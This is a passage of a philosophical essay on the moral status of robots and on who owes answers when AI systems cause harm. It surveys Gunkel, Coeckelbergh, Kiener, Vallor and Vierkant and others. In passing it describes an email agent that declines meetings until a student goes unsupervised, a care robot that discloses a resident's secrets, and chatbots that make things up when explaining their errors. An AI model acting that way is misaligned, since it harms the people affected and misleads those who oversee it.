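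They think people first respond to an animal or a robot as someone or as something, and afterwards find the properties that justify the response. Industrial farming, for example, treats animals as raw material before anyone asks what the animals can feel. So on the relational view, a being's moral status depends on its relation to us and how we respond to it.

Gunkel reaches this view by taking Levinas's idea that another being makes a demand on us and applying it to robots. He also wants to dismantle the division of the world into persons and things. Coeckelbergh puts less emphasis on machines. He studies how factors such as language, technology and existing social relations shape our view of a being before we assign it any status. He also argues that declaring a being's status helps to create that status, roughly as a registrar's words make two people married.

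Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, point out a further difference. Gunkel grounds a robot's moral status directly in the encounter with it. Coeckelbergh has argued for an indirect status, which a robot gets because people, who matter in themselves, value it. For example, if a patient has grown fond of a care robot, others should not mistreat it, out of respect for the patient.

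Both versions face the charge of relativism, that a being's status will depend on whatever people happen to think. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that this status becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will, and that a community's language limits what anyone can sensibly say about it. This addresses the worry about individual whims, but a whole society could still be wrong. Slavery was a stable social fact, and its opponents needed grounds for saying that their society was wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticize domination, but it is unclear how social facts alone could give them such grounds.

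### Sætra's objections

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, doubts that the relational view escapes the human-centered thinking it attacks. If a robot's status depends on how people perceive and treat it, then people remain the source of all value. What goes on inside the robot is irrelevant, so the relation runs in only one direction. He calls the view neo-anthropocentrism, but grants that it moves past the chauvinist idea that only humans count.

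Coeckelbergh had already answered a version of this criticism at a workshop in Cambridge. According to Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Coeckelbergh suggested that the relational approach is anthropocentric in how we know things but not necessarily in its morals. People can only judge from a human standpoint, but they need not put humans first. The distinction is fair, but it does not remove the one-sidedness. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, repeats the charge of anthropocentrism against Gunkel and adds that judging case by case gives people too little guidance on how to act.

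Sætra also argues that the relational view is really a version of the properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on its properties. For example, if my bond with one Paro, a robotic seal, creates duties only to that one, I have no duties to an identical Paro on the shelf. If every Paro counts because people *could* bond with it, then its moral standing depends on a property of the robot, its capacity to attract people.

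Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. They argue that properties matter as they appear to us within a relation, and that we find the morally important ones only after we have responded. They return the accusation by calling the properties approach a camouflaged form of relationalism. But this does not explain why people bond with Paro more easily than with a toaster, and part of the explanation must be features that Paro's designers gave it before anyone met it. Sætra is right that such features matter, but the properties approach usually bases moral status on other features, such as the ability to suffer, which an appealing robot may lack. The relational view therefore remains a real alternative, but it gives a robot's designers a good deal of influence over its moral status.

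That makes Sætra's remaining objection more pressing. People also grow attached to dolls and security blankets, and in the film *Cast Away* a stranded man befriends a volleyball. If attachment is enough for moral status, the volleyball has it. Otherwise, someone must decide which attachments count. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that one man's feelings do not make a social fact. But then the community would decide, which again raises Gunkel's own question about who answers for such decisions.

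The exchange has been friendly. Gunkel edited Sætra's article and Coeckelbergh reviewed it. In their editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022) call the article "an important counterpoint".

### An experiment with AI-generated art

If people project a mind onto something after interacting with it, then interacting with an AI system should change how they rate its mind. Lima and colleagues tested this with an image generator. They first showed 45 people pictures made by the generator, asked them to guess whether a person or a program had made each one, and kept the ten that divided opinion most.

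In the first study, 140 people put a price between $0 and $10,000 on each of the ten images. They also rated the system on scales from 0 to 4, some before seeing the images and some after. "Agency" here covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and "experience" covers feelings such as pain and happiness.

| Average answer | Rated the system before seeing the images | Rated it afterwards |
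|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ability to create art | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| Ability to experience art | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| Price per image | $2,149 | $3,244 |

The differences in agency and experience were small enough to be due to chance. The two art ratings were somewhat higher afterwards, but this difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how much each person had offered for the images. The clear difference was that people who had first thought about the system's mind offered about a third less for its pictures.

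The second study, with 263 people, drew on Coeckelbergh's idea of indirect status. After pricing each image, participants saw what others had supposedly thought it was worth. Some saw the real median from the first study, some a third of it and some three times as much. A comparison group rated the system before seeing any images. When asked directly about the system's moral status, such as whether it deserved protection or could have rights, participants gave an average answer of 1.17 out of 4, with no significant difference between the groups. But those who saw the inflated prices rated the system's agency lower than the comparison group did (1.31 against 1.86), whereas one might expect a higher rating if being valued raised a machine's standing.

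Lima and colleagues conclude that relations and properties may be intertwined, since thinking about a machine's mind changed how people treated its work. This gives Sætra some support, though pricing a picture lower is very different from treating a machine worse. The finding that the moral status people gave the machine did not change is only weak evidence against Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. As the researchers acknowledge, pricing ten pictures is hardly a relationship. They also planned the first study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one. No survey could settle whether people *ought* to base moral status on relations. A fairer test of the psychological claim would be to ask people about the mind of a robot like Jibo before it arrives, and again after they have lived with it for months and are used to it.

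## Can owing answers to affected people close the responsibility gap?

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe a patient who uploads her lab results to an automated diagnostic system, whose mistake leaves her permanently disabled. On Coeckelbergh's view, somebody owes her an explanation. Vallor and Vierkant write that "someone must have this duty, or else there is no responsibility exchange". But engineers, data scientists and a medical evaluator who checks samples of the output all had a part in the system, and none of them has met her.

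The hardest objection to using answerability to close the responsibility gap is that an answer has to come from a particular person, and it seems that nobody can pick that person without first deciding who was responsible, which was the original problem. The difficulty is easy to miss when a bank refuses a loan, because everyone knows the bank made the decision. When many people contributed, Gunkel's question returns, since someone has to decide which of them must answer to the patient.

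The objection is weaker if a person can owe an answer without being to blame. Accident investigators question people before they know who was at fault, and the answers help them find out. Similarly, the patient can ask her question before anyone has been found at fault, as long as she has a good reason to ask a particular person rather than a passerby.

### Answering without fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener offers such a reason in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He argues that a person owes an answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not careless and could not have foreseen it. He calls this strict moral answerability, because lawyers call an offense "strict" when it requires no bad intention or negligence.

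Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child despite taking all reasonable care. Like every driver, he had a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener then borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to do what a reason required, it persists as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, parents who fail to take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize.

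The driver cannot undo the death, but he would wrong the parents again if he called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The next best thing is to tell them what happened, explain what care he took and acknowledge his part. A sentence or two may be enough. Kiener concludes that the parents have a right to this answer, and that the driver is responsible for the death in a sense that does not imply blame.

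He presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, who has written widely on answerability, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment and gives him no reason to act differently in future. Yet the driver seems to owe the parents more than common decency. A passenger in the lorry would owe them decency too, but the parents would not expect the passenger to account for the death. Kiener can explain this difference, because only the driver caused the death and had a duty to guard against it.

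If Kiener is right, people can owe answers for what an AI system does even when they meet neither the control condition nor the epistemic condition. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes. Carol designed its software and Dan runs it, and neither is at fault.

| How the crash happens | Who owes an answer |
|---|---|
| An anomaly in Carol's system and an effect of Dan's settings both make the car accelerate, and either would have been enough | Carol and Dan |
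| Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan's fuel-saving tires grip badly in the wet; the crash needs both | Carol and Dan |
| Dan's settings make the car accelerate; otherwise, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done so | Dan only |

Where both owe an answer, each owes it for the whole crash. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with each person's slice shrinking as more people share it. A larger contribution may strengthen someone's duty to answer, and may be a reason to approach them first, but it doesn't make the others only partly answerable. His verdict on the backup system is less convincing, because Carol's system was as dangerous as Dan's settings and the victims would have good reason to ask her about it.

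Kiener thinks everyone who develops or uses such a car, including testers, interface designers and executives, has a duty to guard against crashes. In Tempe, the safety driver, the engineers who chose the one-second hold on braking and the managers who removed the second employee would all owe Elaine Herzberg's family an answer. Arizona's officials are a harder case, because they contributed mainly by failing to act, and Kiener sets aside the problem of how omissions cause harm. Still, Kiener finds an abundance of responsible people where Matthias feared there would be none.

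### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody could make all these people answer in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone may volunteer to take responsibility, which permits others to hold that person answerable. This does not help when nobody volunteers, or when a company volunteers its most junior employee.

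The dilemma would be severe if people owed punishment, but it is milder when they owe answers. Uber could have asked everyone involved what they did and given the family a single account. Starting with the people who contributed most is not arbitrary either, as Kiener's own remark about larger contributions implies. Someone still has to choose whom to ask, but a mistake does less damage, because a person who had little to do with the harm can say so and name someone else. However, everyone may do this, as Gunkel's examples of people passing blame up and down a hierarchy show.

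Even if everyone answers, each may truthfully say that they took reasonable care. A family who thinks someone deserves blame will then have nobody to blame. Kiener replies that blame is appropriate only if the answers reveal fault, and he challenges those who still see a gap to explain what else people need. His reply is reasonable for accidents in which nobody was at fault, but it depends on the answers being honest and complete.

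### Delegating to an AI agent

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply strict answerability to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting instead of only answering questions. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent handle her email. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she would gain nothing from it if she had to approve every action.

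They propose that she control it mainly in advance. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should consider and when it must ask her. Afterwards she reads its records, looks for patterns and revises her instructions. Suppose the records show that the agent has declined so many meetings that a student has gone without supervision. The student can demand an answer from her even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed each request.

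The research head's answer should depend on what went wrong. If her instructions were adequate and she checked the records properly, she owes an account but deserves no blame. If she was careless, she may deserve blame as well. If the software failed to follow good instructions, its provider must answer. Sometimes she and the provider will each be fully answerable for the same harm.

Baum and colleagues also reply to Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The research head had no such opportunity when the agent declined a particular meeting. But she could take precautions against that kind of harm beforehand, and Baum and colleagues argue that this earlier opportunity is enough.

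Kiener's dilemma looks easier here. He and his coauthors call the choice of whom to ask first a "tractable problem", which is plausible when there is one user and one provider. But they leave out cases with several users or several interacting agents, where there would be far more people to ask. They also leave open who must pay compensation. They acknowledge that affected people need recognized standing and resources before they can challenge anyone. The student might also not know that an agent had declined her requests.

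### A shared duty to assign the task

Someone has to set up such arrangements before any harm occurs. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) helps explain who should do this. She distinguishes liability for what one has done, a duty of care for some task, and the obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. She thinks debates about AI focus on liability and, to some extent, justification, and she wants to add a duty of care that everyone shares.

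Buddeberg takes this idea partly from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people who can reason with one another are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. In the diagnosis case, the developers, the hospital and the lawmakers would share a duty to name someone who will answer to patients. If they named nobody, they would have to answer for that failure. This goes further than Gunkel, who says people answer for how they assign responsibility but does not say who has to assign it.

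She also draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, according to their position and power. Buddeberg applies this to workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI companies, often on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. AI affects these workers even if no AI system has made a decision about them, so people who ask only who is owed an explanation of a decision will overlook them.

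But a duty that everyone shares is easy for each person to neglect. Vallor and Vierkant object that proposals to hold society as a whole responsible give nobody a clear obligation. Buddeberg can point to institutions with definite tasks, such as the European AI Office, though she concedes that many people will follow their own interests instead.

### The vulnerability gap

Someone whose job is to answer may still be the wrong person to do it. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee at a help desk who faces a stranded passenger. An automated system has made the arrangements, and the employee can only read out what is on the screen. The passenger's anger may hurt the employee, but she did not cause the problem and cannot solve it.

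Vallor and Vierkant think philosophers have misidentified the source of the responsibility gap. They call the control and epistemic conditions a "red herring", because people often lack control and knowledge even when no AI is involved. Psychological experiments suggest that hunger, tiredness and hidden biases influence people's decisions, and that people often invent reasons for them afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how robust some of these findings are.

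Their medical example does not depend on the experiments. A doctor may not know why she missed a diagnosis, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it. The same is true if a doctor invented and built a diagnostic system that only she uses. She may understand an error it makes no better than a large team would, but the patient knows whom to ask.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that no one in the large team is vulnerable to the patient. An ordinary doctor risks her reputation, income and confidence, and she has to face the patient's distress. The automated system can harm the patient just as badly, but the software feels nothing and the organization shields its staff from the patient. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. They note that it already existed in large companies and bureaucracies, and that AI makes it worse by splitting decisions into smaller pieces.

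They take the responsibility patient and the problem of "many hands" and "many things" from Coeckelbergh, and share his aim of making the people behind AI more answerable. But they say his proposal does not fully explain why it matters who answers. In their view, a clear explanation is not enough if the person giving it has nothing at stake.

This is why they look to future conduct. They follow philosophers such as Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think people hold one another responsible largely to become more responsible. On this view, responsibility is a skill, like mountain biking, that people maintain through practice and other people's reactions. A doctor who sees how badly she has let a patient down may start checking her guesses with a colleague. She can learn to do this even if she could not have avoided the first mistake.

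However, future improvement cannot be the only reason to answer. If the doctor retires the day after her mistake, she has no future diagnoses to improve, but she still owes the patient an answer. Coeckelbergh's appeal to respect for the person affected explains this better. Vallor and Vierkant do say that such exchanges also matter for trust and self-understanding. They admit that they have identified the vulnerability gap but not yet found a way to close it.

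### Answers from machines

Coeckelbergh thinks that people must do the explaining. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, objects that if responsibility is a conversation between the one who acts and the one affected, a person who speaks for the machine is only a substitute. He would like some devices to recognize when users want an answer and to give one. For example, a music app could say that it recommended a song because a record label had paid for it. A household robot could say that it dimmed the lights at seven because its owner sleeps better that way.

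Tigard worries that people lose their connection to the world when the technology around them acts for reasons they cannot discover. His proposal is modest in that he does not regard machines as moral agents or insist that designers build such devices, and he recognizes that the devices might deceive people.

Tigard's objection to Coeckelbergh works only if the machine itself acts in the relevant sense. Coeckelbergh would say that the bank refuses the loan, so an employee who explains the refusal is not a substitute for the program. Tigard's objection is stronger in the case of the dimmed lights, where no person made the particular decision and the owner just wants to know what happened.

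Mario Kropf (2026) goes further in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, arguing that people may demand explanations from a robot when its actions affect their interests. He imagines a robot that leads a group discussion in a nursing home and reveals things a resident, Tom, wanted to keep private. If another resident had done this, Tom could ask her why. Kropf thinks Tom can ask the robot too, because its priorities and learned patterns guide its behavior somewhat as reasons guide a person's.

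But Kropf also says that a good answer must be sincere, and current robots cannot be sincere in the full sense. The robot can say "I'm sorry" without feeling remorse. At most, its explanation can reliably reflect the processes that produced its behavior. So he considers care robots answerable in a limited sense, but not accountable, meaning that they are not suitable targets for blame.

Even this minimal sincerity is hard to guarantee. Vallor and Vierkant point out that chatbots such as ChatGPT often make things up when people ask them to explain their errors. Tom probably also wants to know why the nursing home gave a robot access to his secrets, and whether it will happen again. A robot might supply some of the facts, but only the staff can defend the decision to use it and promise to change. Tigard and Kropf show that a machine's answer can be useful, which Coeckelbergh can accept, but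 they do not show that it can replace the answer people owe.

### What people want to be told

Coeckelbergh suggested asking affected people what kind of explanation they need. Vallor, Vierkant and colleagues in law and computer science took a similar approach in a project called Making Systems Answer. It was to run for 30 months from January 2022 with more than £559,000 in funding, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*.

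*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (2023), a poster by Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, cites Coeckelbergh for the turn toward the people affected. The researchers held 12 scoping conversations and 13 interviews with people who work in health, finance and government, such as clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. They also planned four focus groups of eight people, one for each field and one for the public. Most participants were therefore professionals, and their views are only indirect evidence of what patients or bank customers want.

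Hatherall and colleagues call their findings tentative. Affected people wanted to know how a system works, why it does what it does and who else relies on it. The last question mattered more in health, where people might ask whether their own doctor uses the system often or whether similar patients depend on it. They would accept answers from the system itself when little was at stake, as long as the answers were short, were accurate or open about their limits, and allowed follow-up questions. Organizations saw the need to give answers, but their ideas about which answers to give came from experience before they used AI.

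The team's fuller analysis of the focus groups, published in January 2025, found that answers help in some contexts, and that people often need to hear what will happen in future and how an organization's values are built into a system before they can trust it. Professionals and members of the public also disagreed about what counts as harm.

The wish to know "why" supports Coeckelbergh, and so does the interest in values, since a person has to defend an organization's values. The disagreement about harm means that organizations may not recognize the harm someone wants them to explain, which is another reason to follow his advice and ask affected people. But someone who asks "who else relies on it?" wants evidence that the system can be trusted, not the reasons behind a decision. Questions about the future also go beyond his central example, in which someone asks why an agent did something,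 though they fit Vallor and Vierkant's emphasis on improvement.

The finding that people accept answers from machines is the most serious challenge to Coeckelbergh's claim that humans should do the explaining. He could reply that people may accept less than they are owed, and that the finding covers only low-stakes cases. Both points are fair, but if someone is content to let an app explain a song recommendation, it is hard to see why a person must do it.

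The project also produced a handbook and a prototype dialogue tool, which the University of Edinburgh says might help fill some of the gaps between large organizations and the vulnerable people they affect. Hatherall and colleagues describe the tool as a mediator that connects users with the organizations and people who can answer them. It could save the patient with the wrong diagnosis a long search, provided that the organization had already decided who should answer her.
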